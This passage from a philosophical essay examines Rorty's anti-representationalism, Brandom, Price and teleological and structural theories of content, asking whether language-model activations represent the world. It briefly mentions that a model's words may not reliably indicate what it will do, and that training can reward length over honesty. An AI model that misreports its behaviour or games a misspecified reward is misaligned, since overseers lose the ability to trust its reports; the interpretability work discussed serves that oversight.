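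Rorty thought that calling a property natural was a way of complimenting present-day physics. We find out which properties are natural by consulting our most successful theories, so we cannot cite their naturalness to explain why those theories succeed. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses Lewis's idea that way. But Lewis wanted it mainly to explain how a word can refer to one thing rather than another, which is not the role premise 1 gives to representation. A follower of Davidson, who thinks there is no further fact about reference, will deny that this needs explaining. Researchers who ask whether a model's state stands for France or for the miscellaneous set of passages that activate it face the same choice between Lewis and Davidson.

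### Three lines erased and one kept

Rorty wanted to give up other relations between the self and the world besides representation. "Non-Reductive Physicalism", another essay in the 1991 volume, draws these relations as lines. Rorty thought philosophers had inherited from Kant a picture with four kinds of line, and he kept only causation, which connects the world and the body. He erased representation, which connects beliefs with the things they depict; constitution, which runs from the mind's basic concepts to the world they help form; and making true, which runs from the world to the beliefs it verifies.

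Without representation, Rorty's account still includes causation and justification. When the ferry docks, light from it reaches a resident's eyes and causes him to believe that the ferry is in, and that belief leads him to pick up his bag. The belief may also justify other beliefs, but justification holds only among beliefs, inside the self. Rorty called the position non-reductive because we can describe the same event as a change of belief or as a change in the brain, and neither description makes the other unnecessary. Applied to an AI model, this account allows the claims that a property is decodable from a state and that the model uses the state, but not the claim that the state is about the world, if "about" names a further relation.

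Rorty had different reasons for rejecting constitution, making true and representation, and some are better than others. He was right to reject constitution if Davidson was right to reject the division between scheme and content. Rorty was also right to reject making true if there are no separate facts to make sentences true, but Davidson defended that claim with the slingshot argument, which is doubtful. Rejecting representation is justified only if the argument from the missing test succeeds.

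Critics have often called Rorty an idealist, someone who thinks the world depends on our minds or language. But an idealist has to say that minds or language constitute the world, and Rorty discarded the relation of constitution. He said that once it is useful to talk about mountains, one of the obvious truths about them is that they were there before anyone talked about them. Huetter argues that these critics overlook that Rorty changed the subject from what exists to what difference a description makes to action.

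Rorty did not consider himself an antirealist either. An antirealist about ethics typically says that moral sentences don't match any facts but sentences about rocks do. Rorty argued in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if truth is never a relation between sentences and things that are not sentences, it is pointless to ask which true sentences stand in that relation. On his view, "Cruelty is wrong" and "Granite is hard" differ in subject matter and in how we justify them, but neither corresponds to reality better than the other. He held that realists and antirealists disagree only because both think some sentences might represent reality.

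It is less clear why Rorty should keep causation. Price suggests that our causal concepts may depend on our being agents who deliberate. If so, the causal relation that Rorty kept also reflects our own perspective. Rorty could accept this, since he never said that causal talk mirrors reality. He kept it because we cannot explain how people acquire and change beliefs without it. But then the test for keeping a relation is whether it helps us explain something, and researchers who find that "representation" helps them explain a network can appeal to the same test.

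### Brandom's argument from authority

Robert Brandom, a former student of Rorty's, thinks that the deeper reason for Rorty's hostility to representation lies in a view about authority. He reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. To represent something is to answer to it. The thing represented sets the standard for whether the representation is correct, and so has authority over it.
2. Authority exists only where people treat someone or something as having it. A referee's whistle stops a match because the players treat it as stopping the match.
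3. Reality does not take part in human practices and cannot hold anyone responsible.
4. So reality has no authority over what we say, and we answer only to one another.

Rorty saw this argument as continuing the work of the Enlightenment, which freed people from having to answer to God about how to act. He wanted a second stage to free them from having to answer to Reality about what to think.

This argument doesn't depend on any claim about tests or explanations, so the replies of Williams and Lewis don't apply to it. Its weak point is the last step. The premises imply only that reality has no authority *of its own*, and Brandom, drawing on Hegel, argues that people can give authority to things. Suppose that grain merchants agree to settle prices by weighing each sack on a balance. The balance matters only because of their agreement, but once they have agreed, the sack determines whether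 their claims about its weight are correct. They can't decide how heavy it is, and before the weighing they may all be wrong about it.

Rorty might say that people remain in charge of every verdict, because the merchants still have to read the balance and judge whether it is faulty. That is true, but it does not follow that a sack weighs whatever they say it does. Rorty could not have wanted to claim so, since he did not identify truth with agreement. Brandom's version therefore leaves room for representation as a status that a practice confers. A state inside a model could be correct or incorrect about Paris if people held it to that standard, but the standard would come from their practice and not from the state's link to the city alone.

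### How much of truth to keep

In "Pragmatism, Davidson and Truth" (1986), as Sandbothe recounts, Rorty listed three uses that he thought the word "true" has once we stop using it to explain success. We use it to endorse what someone has said. We use it to caution, as in "your belief is perfectly justified, but perhaps not true", which reminds us that things may still go badly if we act on the belief. An interpreter uses it disquotationally, in theorems of Tarski's kind. Davidson replied in 1987 that he largely agreed with the paper. He accepted that his view was neither a coherence theory nor a correspondence theory, and that he was telling the sceptic to get lost rather than answering him.

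Three years later Davidson nevertheless called truth a crucially important explanatory concept. With a full theory of truth for the residents' language, the visitor to the harbour town could explain and predict much of what they say. Truth is part of this theory, but not as the cause of anything they achieve. Davidson was therefore not returning to the view that beliefs succeed because they are true, and his claim is compatible with the argument from the missing test.

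In 1995 Rorty withdrew his statement that "true" has no explanatory use. But he denied that the word has a special place in the visitor's theory, which is just as much a theory of meaning and of rationality. He also saw no deep reason why we use the same word for what valid inference preserves and for warning people that they may be mistaken. Davidson agreed about the word, but still insisted that truth, along with concepts such as belief and meaning, is essential to thought and cannot be reduced to anything simpler.

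This rests on Davidson's view of what it takes to have beliefs. In a passage Price quotes, Davidson imagines two creatures that usually respond alike to the same situation. If only one responds, and the expected danger does not appear, there is room for the idea of a mistake. A creature that grasps this idea understands the difference between believing something and its being true, and Davidson held that a creature cannot think without understanding that difference. He also refused to call himself a pragmatist, because he thought pragmatists reduced truth to what we are entitled to assert.

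Rorty changed part of his view in 2000, in a reply to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, as Rydenfelt (2026) describes in *Remnants of Representationalism*. Ramberg had argued that we cannot treat anyone as describing the world without also treating them as an agent who follows norms and makes errors. Rorty accepted this and called the vocabulary of agency inescapable. He also admitted that he had been wrong to go from attacking accurate representation to denying "that true statements get things right". On his new view, most of what we say about a subject is right, but the subject is worth talking about because doing so is useful. He still denied that the search for truth is distinct from the search for happiness. He also denied that the patterns we pick out by talking about positrons are more real than those the Greeks picked out by talking about Zeus, and held that they differ only in usefulness.

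Rorty lets evidence decide between claims within a vocabulary and usefulness decide between vocabularies. Rydenfelt objects that evidence and usefulness belong together, because one way for a vocabulary to be useful is for the predictions people make with it to come true, which is also evidence. Quine thought belief in Homer's gods was a scientific error for this kind of reason, since people can organize experience better by positing physical objects. Rydenfelt's objection is a good one, and it matters when researchers choose between two dictionaries of features for the same model. If one dictionary gives much worse predictions, that is evidence against the features it lists and not just a reason to prefer another way of talking.

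### Price on truth as a norm

Even after these concessions, Rorty denied that we aim at truth over and above justification. In his 1995 paper *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, he argued that pragmatists should ignore the distinction between the two because it makes no difference to what anyone decides to do. If I doubt whether one of my beliefs is true, all I can do is ask whether it is justified.

Price accepts the pragmatist test and argues that truth passes it. He distinguishes three norms of assertion, which require a speaker to be sincere, to have adequate grounds, and to say what is true. To find out what the norm of truth contributes, he imagines a community, the Mo'ans, who observe only the other two. One Mo'an says that the ferry is in dock and another says that it is not. Both are sincere, and each has grounds he considers good. Neither has broken a rule, so neither has any reason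 to object to the other. It is as if each had begun with "my own opinion is", and their conversation is "a mere roll call of individual opinion". Among speakers who also observe the norm of truth, disagreement is a sign that someone is at fault, even before anybody knows who. This gives them a reason to argue, compare evidence and change their minds, so the norm makes a large difference to their behaviour.

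Rorty replied that there could be no such community. He argued that a radical interpreter would have no reason to treat the Mo'ans' noises as assertions if they never tried to correct one another, and that people cannot justify a claim by their own standards unless they know what it is to justify one to others. Price thinks this reply strengthens his own case, because if speakers who lack the norm would not be making assertions at all, the norm makes even more difference than he had claimed.

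He is right that Rorty concedes in his reply the need for some norm of mutual correction. But Rorty can still question whether that norm is truth. People might argue because each is obliged to justify claims to everyone else, including better-informed future audiences, and this obligation would also give the two speakers at the harbour something to discuss. But suppose that each speaker can already satisfy every audience available to him. Both would then have met the obligation, yet we would still think that one of them is wrong about the ferry. Rorty could appeal to an audience that nobody has yet encountered, but it is hard to say which imagined audience is better without saying which is more likely to be right about the ferry.

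Price's argument does not bring representation back. Knowles (2026) notes that Price considers representationalism scientifically suspect, even though philosophers who call themselves naturalists often take it for granted. His account of how the norm could have arisen refers only to what speakers do. They begin to treat disagreement as a fault and to praise or blame one another accordingly. This explains why people who talk to one another need the idea of being wrong. A pattern of activations inside a model does not disagree with anyone, so the account alone does not explain what it would be for such a pattern to be wrong.

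## Which inner states Rorty's argument leaves standing

Rorty's argument was about people's claims and how they defend them. Philosophers had pictured the mind as a mirror so that they could say which claims count as knowledge. A psychologist who posits an inner state to explain how someone catches a ball has a different aim, and so does a researcher looking for the direction in a network that separates Spanish from French. Rorty was much more sympathetic to psychologists in 1979 than when he wrote about them again in 2004.

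### Causes of recognition and grounds for it

In chapter V of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, "Epistemology and Empirical Psychology", Rorty defended psychologists against philosophers who shared his dislike of the idea that the mind is an inner mirror. Gilbert Ryle and Norman Malcolm thought that the inner processes psychologists describe could not explain what they were meant to. Malcolm argued that such explanations lead to a regress. If a woman recognizes a dog because what she sees fits a model of a dog stored in her mind, she would also have to recognize that it fits, which would take another model, and so on.

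Rorty replied that the regress starts only if the fit is her reason for calling the animal a dog. She would then have to know her reason, and we could ask how she knows it. But a psychologist can treat the fitting as a process inside her that causes her to say "dog". A coin-sorting machine drops coins through holes of different sizes, and nobody asks how it recognizes that a coin has gone through.

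Rorty used the same distinction against Quine. In 1969 Quine had proposed that philosophers stop trying to give science a foundation and instead study how people get from the stimulation of their nerve endings to a theory of the world. Rorty welcomed the end of the older project but did not think psychology could replace it. If researchers find out which stimulations lead harbour residents to say that the ferry is in dock, they have explained why the residents say so, but whether the residents are entitled to say so is a question for people who know about ferries. Rorty also argued that cognitive science has very little to contribute to epistemology, and that this hardly matters because epistemology is not much use.

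A harder case was Jerry Fodor, who argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the brain, and that these symbols are literally representations. Rorty was prepared to let psychologists posit such a code, but he denied that it could serve as the "ideas" of Descartes and Locke, which a thinker inspects to learn about the external world. Nobody inspects the code in their own brain. A psychologist who says that someone's code has gone wrong is comparing it with a situation she can describe for herself, so the sceptic's question of whether all our inner representations might be wrong together does not arise in her work.

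Rorty also remarked that nobody would have felt the need for psychology if physiology had been simpler. On this view, the psychologist's inner states are legitimate, but only as a convenient substitute for a physical account that is too complicated to use.

### The brain as hardware

In his magazine essay *Against Unity*, Rorty made this point with an analogy from Hilary Putnam. In theory we could predict what a computer will do next from its electrical circuits, but predicting it from the program is much easier. Neurologists may one day be able to predict Rorty's next remark neuron by neuron, but he thought it would still be easier to rely on his habit of interrupting whenever an argument reaches a certain point.

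This suits a philosopher whose friends know his habits, but it suits interpretability poorly. Researchers often turn to a model's activations because the easy way of predicting has failed, or because they suspect that what the model writes doesn't reliably indicate what it will do. They also work at a level between the two in the analogy. "The model represents this passage as Spanish" is neither a statement about circuits nor an ordinary remark about what a speaker thinks.

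Rorty was most doubtful about this middle level, and he explained why in "The Brain as Hardware, Culture as Software", a 2004 article in the journal *Inquiry*. The software in the title is culture, the language and habits that people share, rather than a program in one person's head. Neurologists can study the hardware, and historians, critics and anthropologists can study the software, which leaves little for scientists who hope to find meanings in the brain.

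*what results?* (McCarty, 2007), a post to a mailing list on computing in the humanities, quotes a long passage from the article in which Rorty describes the doubts of "Wittgensteinians", with whom he plainly sympathized. They accept that linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition and other cognitive scientists are clever people engaged in spirited debate. But so were the fifteenth-century Aristotelians, who in Rorty's view contributed nothing to knowledge. Chemistry separated itself from philosophy by producing new technologies, and the Wittgensteinians suspect that cognitive science may never do so. They say Chomsky and Fodor are "building mechanisms in the air", and compare them to the late scholastics whom Francis Bacon criticized.

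By 2004 Rorty was defending the side he had opposed in 1979, but the two positions are compatible. In the book he denied that psychologists make a logical mistake when they posit inner states, and in the article he doubted that they had achieved much by doing so.

One branch of cognitive science has since passed Rorty's test. The networks behind today's language models descend partly from the work of psychologists such as Frank Rosenblatt and David Rumelhart, who built artificial networks to study perception and learning. They owe much less to Chomsky and Fodor, whom Rorty named. But this success does not justify talk of representation, because engineers can train a network without saying what any of its states represents. Techniques such as steering are a better test, because researchers choose which direction in a network's activations to change based on what they think it represents. If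 steering becomes a dependable way to correct models, interpretability will have met the standard that Rorty set for chemistry.

His division of labour is also hard to apply to a language model. The trained weights are a fixed physical structure, which puts them on the hardware side, but nearly everything distinctive about them comes from human writing. Rorty could reply that learning Spanish also alters a person's synapses, and that only someone who already knows Spanish could tell which alterations matter. A probe for Spanish also depends on people who can read the language, because they supply its training labels.

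### Beliefs as inner causes

Rorty accepted that people have inner states. In "Non-Reductive Physicalism" he drew the line between a human being and the rest of the universe at the surface of the body, and said that we explain behaviour by positing or observing causes inside it. He listed beliefs, desires and moods among these causes, along with hormones and synapses. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and Holism in Richard Rorty* contrasts this view with the idea of the mind as a theatre. Rorty thought the mind was just a changing network of beliefs and desires, with no spectator inside.

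A belief could be a state of the brain under another description and still not represent anything. A raised hand at a council meeting, for example, is a contraction of muscles and also a vote against the budget. It counts as a vote because of the rules and the motion under discussion, and it may defeat the motion even though it does not depict the budget. Similarly, a state of the brain could be the belief that the ferry is in because of how it connects with the person's other beliefs and actions, although nothing in it pictures a ferry.

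So Rorty can hold both that beliefs are inner causes and that they do not represent. This leaves the question of what the belief explains, since a physiologist could trace the signals from a resident's eyes to his arm and account for his picking up his bag without mentioning the ferry. Rorty compared the physiological description and the description in terms of beliefs to two ways of describing a table, as a piece of furniture or as a swarm of particles. The table holds up a lamp because it is solid, and this remains true when a physicist explains the forces between the particles.

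The comparison with the table shows that both explanations can be correct, but not that one is irreducible to the other. Physicists can work out from the particles that the table will be solid, and Rorty denied that anyone could work out beliefs from neurons in the same way. To support that denial, he needed an argument of Davidson's. We ascribe beliefs under the principle of charity, but physiologists have no such rule for describing neurons, so there is no reason to expect strict laws connecting the two descriptions.

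If Davidson was right about this, researchers cannot discover what a system believes from its activations alone. They would first have to interpret what it says and does. They might then find that one of its states reliably accompanies a belief they have ascribed to it. "Non-Reductive Physicalism" is compatible with such a finding but doesn't guarantee that a belief will have a single state of its own.

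### Tracking and inferential representation

In *Pluralism, 'world' and the primacy of science*, Price (2013) distinguishes two notions of representation that philosophers often conflate. A state is an e-representation ("e" for environment) if it correlates with some aspect of its surroundings. Whether it is an i-representation depends on its position in a network of inferences or functions. Plainer names for the two are tracking representation and inferential representation. In *Expressivism and Quasi-realism, Local and Global*, Price adopts Allan Gibbard's terms for a similar pair, "tracking" and "denoting".

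A fuel gauge is a clear case of tracking. A float rides on the fuel and controls the needle, so when the tank is half full, the needle points to half. If the float sticks there and the tank runs dry, the needle still points to half, and a driver will say that the gauge is wrong. But the needle still matches the position of the float, so we can't tell from correlation alone whether it is wrong about the fuel or right about the float. The driver settles this because she wants to know about the fuel.

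The fuel gauge's needle has no inferential role until the driver gives it one by reading it. From "the tank is half full" she infers that she has 25 litres, that at 6 litres per 100 kilometres she can drive about 400 kilometres, and that she does not need to stop for fuel before the coast. If she remembers that she has not bought fuel for a month, she has a reason to doubt the reading. Her belief is connected to other beliefs that support it, follow from it or count against it.

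A thermostat falls in between. Its metal strip bends as the room cools, so the strip tracks temperature, and at 18 degrees it closes a switch that starts the boiler. Price's definition covers functional networks as well as inferential ones, so the strip has a position in a network of sorts, but that network consists of one switch. The strip cannot compare its state with a second reading, and the state's only effect is to start the boiler.

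The state that carried "Spanish" in Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 better deserves both titles. It tracked the language of the passage in every task, and replacing it with the state for "French" led the model to name Victor Hugo. This looks like a small inference from the language of a passage to facts about that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, which a person who believed it was French would not do, so the state had a narrower inferential role than the corresponding human belief.

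The swap also separated the two kinds of representation. After the researchers inserted "French" into the processing of a Spanish passage, the state no longer tracked the passage's language, but it had the consequences of "French". It is natural to say that the state was then in error. To say so, we use the state's consequences to determine its content (that the passage is French) and then check the passage, which is in Spanish. If the first step is sound, the second requires no special relation between the state and the world, only Tarski's point that "the passage is French" is true if and only if the passage is French.

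The first step is harder, because what a state tracks does not determine what it is about. Price extends his point about "That's red" to other kinds of remark. Whether people say that rain is likely normally depends on how confident they are that it will rain. A subjectivist concludes that they are reporting that confidence. Price traces to Hume the alternative view that the confidence only explains when people say such things. Price's other examples are remarks about value, which depend on desires, and remarks about causation, which depend on habits of expectation. Similarly, an activation that rises with Spanish text will also rise with the letter "ñ" and with words such as "pero". Its correlation with any of these does not show which of them it is about, if it is about anything.

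Rorty kept both causation and justification, so he could accept both of Price's notions: tracking is a matter of causation, and a place in reasoning is a matter of justification. He rejected a single relation that would both connect a belief causally to its object and justify it, so that a belief about the ferry would be justified by standing in the right relation to the ferry itself. His remark about thermostats and earthworms fits this interpretation, since he objected only to asking whether their representations are accurate.

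### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading, Rorty's argument rules out only the use of inner representations to justify beliefs or to explain what makes them true. The chapter on psychology supports this reading, as does the difference between a thinker's position and an investigator's.

Suppose a man wearing prism glasses, which shift everything he sees ten degrees to the left, reaches for a cup and his hand lands beside it. A psychologist who has recorded the activity of his visual system says that one of its states misrepresents where the cup is. She can compare the state with the cup because she can see the cup without the glasses. Rorty's complaint that representationalists have no separate test of accuracy does not undermine her claim. She relies on her own beliefs about the cup, but she uses them to explain the man's mistake, not to justify the beliefs themselves. She also learns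 from the recorded state that his error arose in vision and not in the muscles of his arm.

Interpretability researchers can usually read the prompt and see for themselves that it is, say, in Spanish. On the narrow reading of Rorty's argument, they may say that a state is decodable, that the model uses it, and that it is about the language of the prompt and sometimes wrong about it. They may also call one of the model's states a belief if the model's behaviour supports a wider interpretation of the model as a believer. Rorty's argument neither supplies that interpretation nor rules it out.

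Researchers may even rely on such a state as evidence, as a driver relies on her gauge. Her knowledge that the gauge has worked so far justifies her reliance on it, so one belief supports another. Rorty's argument rules out the more ambitious claim that a model's answers are true or trustworthy *because* its states mirror reality. When nobody knows the answer to a question, nobody can compare the model's state with the facts, as a psychologist who sees a cup can compare it with a subject's perception of it.

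### The broad reading

On a broad reading of Rorty's argument, all talk of content in inner states is idle. A defender of this reading can argue that the word "misrepresents" contributed nothing in the case of the man in the prism glasses. The psychologist knew that the glasses bend light, that a certain state of the man's visual system varies with the angle of the light, and that this state guides his arm. These facts already imply that he will miss the cup by about ten degrees, and adding that the state is *about* the cup's position yields no further prediction.

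The defender can add that no state has content by itself. The driver's belief that the tank is half full has its content because it is linked to beliefs about litres, distances and petrol stations, and because she shares a language in which people correct one another about such things. The needle has neither the links nor the language. If culture is the software, the content of a single activation can't be found by examining that activation alone.

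On this reading, one can claim that a property is decodable from a state and that the model uses the state, but not that the state is about the world. One may even be able to claim that the model believes something, as long as the claim rests on the model's outputs and other behavior and doesn't identify an inner state that carries the content.

Rorty's 2004 article supports the broad reading, but that reading also assumes that a description of causes always tells us as much as a description that mentions content, and his argument against representationalism does not provide that premise. The premise is nearly true in the prism example, because the mechanism is so simple, but it is not true in a language model. Someone who had only the numbers in the two vectors could not have guessed that exchanging them would make the model name Victor Hugo, whereas someone who knew that one stood for Spanish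 and the other for French could have made a good guess beforehand.

The broad reader can reply that, because the lens labels vectors by the words they promote, the successful guess may show only that the vector for "French" promotes that word and others that often accompany it, such as "Hugo". The label would then be useful as a summary of how the model handles words, but not as a statement about languages. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is a strange objection from someone who thinks such states are not about anything, because it assumes that the state is about words rather than languages.

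Someone who reads Rorty's argument broadly would, to be consistent, have to say that the two descriptions differ only in what they predict, and let experiments decide between them. Researchers could give a model passages in a language it had just learned from a grammar book in the prompt, so that it had not learned in training to associate common words with the language's name. If the same kind of state still appeared and still guided the model's answers, "it registers the language of the passage" would be the better description. By Rorty's standard of usefulness, researchers would then have as good a reason to keep that description as he had to keep talking about causes.

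The narrow reading is therefore the better interpretation of Rorty's argument about knowledge, and the broad one is a bet that psychology will turn out not to need content either. Even on the narrow reading, Rorty only permits us to speak of what a state is about. The driver decides what her gauge is supposed to register, and the psychologist assumes that vision is for locating things such as cups. Nobody has yet made a comparable decision for most of the directions in a language model, and it is not obvious that researchers are looking for one.

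## Theories that ground content in function or structure

Many philosophers think that natural facts about a state, such as its history or its relations to other states, fix what it represents without anyone having to decide. A frog that snaps at a pellet instead of a fly seems to have made a mistake whether or not anyone is watching. If these philosophers are right, a model's state could be about France independently of any interpreter, and Rorty would have no reason to forbid the third claim, that a state is about the world and can be wrong about it.

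### Content as what selection favoured

Teleological theories of content start with the problem of explaining how a mental state can be in error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If a state represented whatever causes it, the content of her belief would be that there is a cat or a small fox, and the belief would be true. The same would go for every apparent mistake, because the content would always include whatever caused the belief.

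Teleological theorists avoid this by appealing to functions, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. On the usual account, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured items of its kind. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau apply this to the part of a system that uses a state, which Millikan calls the consumer. Their theory comes to roughly this. A state *R* represents a condition *C* if:

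1. a consumer responds to *R* with some behaviour *B*;
2. selection favoured that response because *B* was beneficial in the past;
3. *C* is the condition in which *B* brings that benefit.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau illustrates the theory with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Running into a tree helps if there is a leopard, so the first call means that there is a leopard. The call is false if a monkey gives it when there is no leopard.

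Selection need not happen over evolutionary time. Papineau also counts learning, and Fred Dretske counted conditioning. Justin Garson goes further and counts any process that retains some items and discards others because of their effects, even if nothing copies them. Training a neural network would qualify on Garson's account, since it strengthens some patterns of activity and weakens others according to how they affect the output.

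### Content as a match that a system exploits

Structural theories start from the idea behind a map. Let *V* be a set of internal states with a relation *r* among them, and *W* a set of things with a relation *s*. The two sets correspond structurally if there is a one-to-one pairing *f* of states with things such that, for any states *a* and *b*,

*r*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *s*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

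The relations can be of quite different kinds. On a thermometer, height stands in for warmth.

Structural correspondences are far too easy to find to determine content on their own. Three activations along a line can be matched in order with London, Paris and Rome from north to south, but equally well with three kings by date of accession or three pebbles by weight. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports broad agreement that the system must also exploit the correspondence. It must perform a task using a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and its success must depend on how close the resemblance is.

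The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections. According to some models of route planning, before the rat moves, activity spreads through these connections from the cell for its present location and reaches the cell for its goal first along the shortest route. Suppose the goal is food, and activity reaches its cell in two steps through a doorway and in five through a tunnel. The rat takes the doorway and gets to the food quickly because the connections match the layout of the maze. If an experimenter has bricked up the doorway, the connections no longer match the layout, and the rat's map is wrong.

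This gives structural theorists a reply to Rorty's complaint that we can test accuracy only by looking at success. In principle, an experimenter could compare the connections with the maze before the rat sets off and use the comparison to predict where the rat will go wrong.

Nicholas Shea, who has developed the theory in most detail, adds a teleological requirement. An outcome counts as a success only if evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilized the task. Otherwise a theorist could invent a task to suit whatever correspondence she had found.

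### What nature supposed

Rorty answered Papineau and Millikan by denying that biology lets us avoid interpretation. He argued that finding out what nature "supposed" a state to represent is as open to interpretation as finding out what a speaker means.

An example that Daniel Dennett took from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg shows why someone might think so. Human vision is very sensitive to shapes with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before people built churches and bridges, nearly the only things with such a shape were animals facing the observer, so the response worked as an alarm that something was looking at you. The alarm could represent symmetry, the front of an animal or the fact of being watched. These went together in our ancestors' surroundings, so a response to one was a response to all. Today a church front sets off the alarm, which is an error if the alarm represents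 being watched but not if it represents symmetry.

The three-part definition above favours "being watched" as the content, since that is when turning to look is useful. Karen Neander, who also held a teleological theory, tied the content of a perceptual state more closely to the features that trigger it, which favours "symmetry". She and Millikan could agree on every fact about the ancestors and still disagree about the content. Rorty could compare them to two translators who interpret the same speaker differently.

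Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, discusses a similar disagreement with Dennett, who thinks that we understand natural design by interpreting it much as we interpret a person. Her best reply is that uncertainty about what selection favoured is local. A visitor to the harbour who changes her mind about the word "vesh" has to revise her translations of other words and her view of what the residents believe, whereas a biologist who changes her mind about the symmetry alarm does not have to revise her view of what the heart is for. The biologist also does not need a principle of charity, because she has no reason to assume that organs or cells mostly do what they are for; most sperm cells never fertilize an egg. And she can choose only among effects that the alarm response actually had on survival, which rules out the proposal that it represents the tides.

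Rorty therefore exaggerated the similarity between reading functions off a history of selection and interpreting a stranger. The history leaves much less room for choice, although on Millikan's reply it may still leave a few candidates. It is also unclear how much a perfect similarity would help Rorty. Davidson thought that an interpreter can settle most of what a speaker means, so a state whose content was exactly as open to interpretation as a speaker's words would have as much content as an English sentence. It would lack only the independence from interpreters that Millikan and Papineau wanted.

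### An objective that someone wrote down

Engineers do not have to guess which criterion a language model's training applied, because they chose it. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the next token of an existing text and computes

loss = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a text continues "The Battle of Hastings took place in" with "1066", and treat the year as one token. If the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. At 0.8 the loss would be about 0.22. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for a vast number of tokens.

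Rorty's answer still applies here, even though the training criterion is written down. Biologists can also write down the criterion for natural selection, which is roughly to leave as many descendants as possible, but they cannot tell from it whether the alarm is for symmetry or for being watched. Likewise, the formula for the loss sets a standard for the model's output but contains nothing about any direction in the model's activations, so someone still has to work out how a given direction helped to lower the loss.

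AI researchers are much better placed than biologists to test which content a system's history supports. They can save copies of a model throughout training, disable a direction in one of them and measure how much the loss rises on different kinds of text. They can also train a second model on altered texts in which two candidate contents no longer always occur together, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of vision in a different environment. These experiments can eliminate candidates without relying on what an interpreter finds natural. If two candidates always occurred together in the original training text, though, the original model's history gives no reason to favour one over the other.

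The engineers' intentions pose a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory meant to explain how content first arises cannot rely on functions that depend on someone's intentions, because intentions already have content. If a state were about France only because engineers wanted it to be, the theory would again depend on an interpreter. A teleological theorist should therefore treat the loss function as part of a mechanism and ignore what anyone meant it to do. For example, if engineers want honest answers but their code rewards long ones, training will favour states that make answers longer.

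Dennett was less troubled by content that derives from a designer. Nanay (2006) quotes his view that human intentionality, the capacity of our thoughts to be about things, is "highly derived, and in just the same way" as that of robots, since natural selection designed us. This is a good reason not to deny that a model's states have content just because people designed the model. But it helps Rorty's opponents only if nature's designs are facts that we discover, and Rorty disputed that.

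### What language models' training selects for

The best-known argument that language models satisfy a teleological theory comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that some of a model's vectors can be about things like dogs or uranium even if the model was trained only on text. The published version (2026) sets two conditions. A state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They do not claim that a model whose states meet both conditions has a mind or understands anything.

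They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people's writing carries information about what they see and do. A model is connected with uranium through other people's words, but so is almost everyone who has heard of uranium. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the same point and argues that the real difficulty is meeting the second condition. Iwan Williams is more cautious about the first. People constantly mention things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This is a reason to doubt that a model has states that register the presence of coconuts. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model has a state connected with a stable fact, such as where Paris is, since many people who write about Paris do so because of where it is.

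For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. During this stage, developers reward factual accuracy. A state that helps the model give true answers survives because of the information it carries, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough, mostly in closed domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move.

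Pre-training deserves less weight in the teleological argument. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that models meet the teleological condition along with several others, but they acknowledge that pre-training applies no direct pressure to represent the world or the truth. Predicting "1066" as the date of the Battle of Hastings lowers the loss only if the text continues with "1066". If a printer has mistakenly set "1067", a model does better by predicting "1067", regardless of when the battle took place. So if content is defined by what has to be true for a prediction to be beneficial, the content is about text.

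*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws this conclusion about pre-trained models in general, arguing that their activation vectors and features represent co-occurrence statistics, that is, facts about which expressions appear together. A defender of the view that these states represent the world can answer that misprints are rare. A state that tracks when battles happened lowers the loss across thousands of texts because the battles caused people to write what they did. That is true, but the case has the same structure as the church front example, with the statistics in place of the symmetry and the battle in place of the watching animal. The difference is that the benefit here depends on the statistics, which are the nearer of the two, rather than on the battle.

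The conference paper's second claim is that fine-tuning redirects these states toward the human beliefs expressed in texts and in ratings of a model's answers. If all the raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward "Sydney", and training will favour whatever states produce that answer. To earn its reward, an answer has to match what the raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers use raters only because raters are mostly right, and would replace them if they were not. The practice as a whole would then have the function of making answers true, and the model's states would inherit that function. Both descriptions fit the process, but they differ over how far back in the chain of causes to look for the benefit.

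Some training now doesn't depend on raters' opinions. When a developer rewards a model for writing a program that passes a test, the program has to run correctly, whatever anyone believes about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of a robot's movements. At least some states in such a system persist because they help it choose actions that succeed, and an action such as grasping a cup succeeds only if the cup is there. The claim that fine-tuned states represent human beliefs is therefore most plausible for models whose rewards came only from people's judgments.

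In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) makes the more general objection that teleological theories are credible for animals but not for systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. A frog goes hungry if its detector misfires, but a language model faces no comparable consequence, and its connection with the world comes from the people who rate it. He adds that a cat has a grasp of what mice are without any language, and that a child learns the word "cat" after meeting cats.

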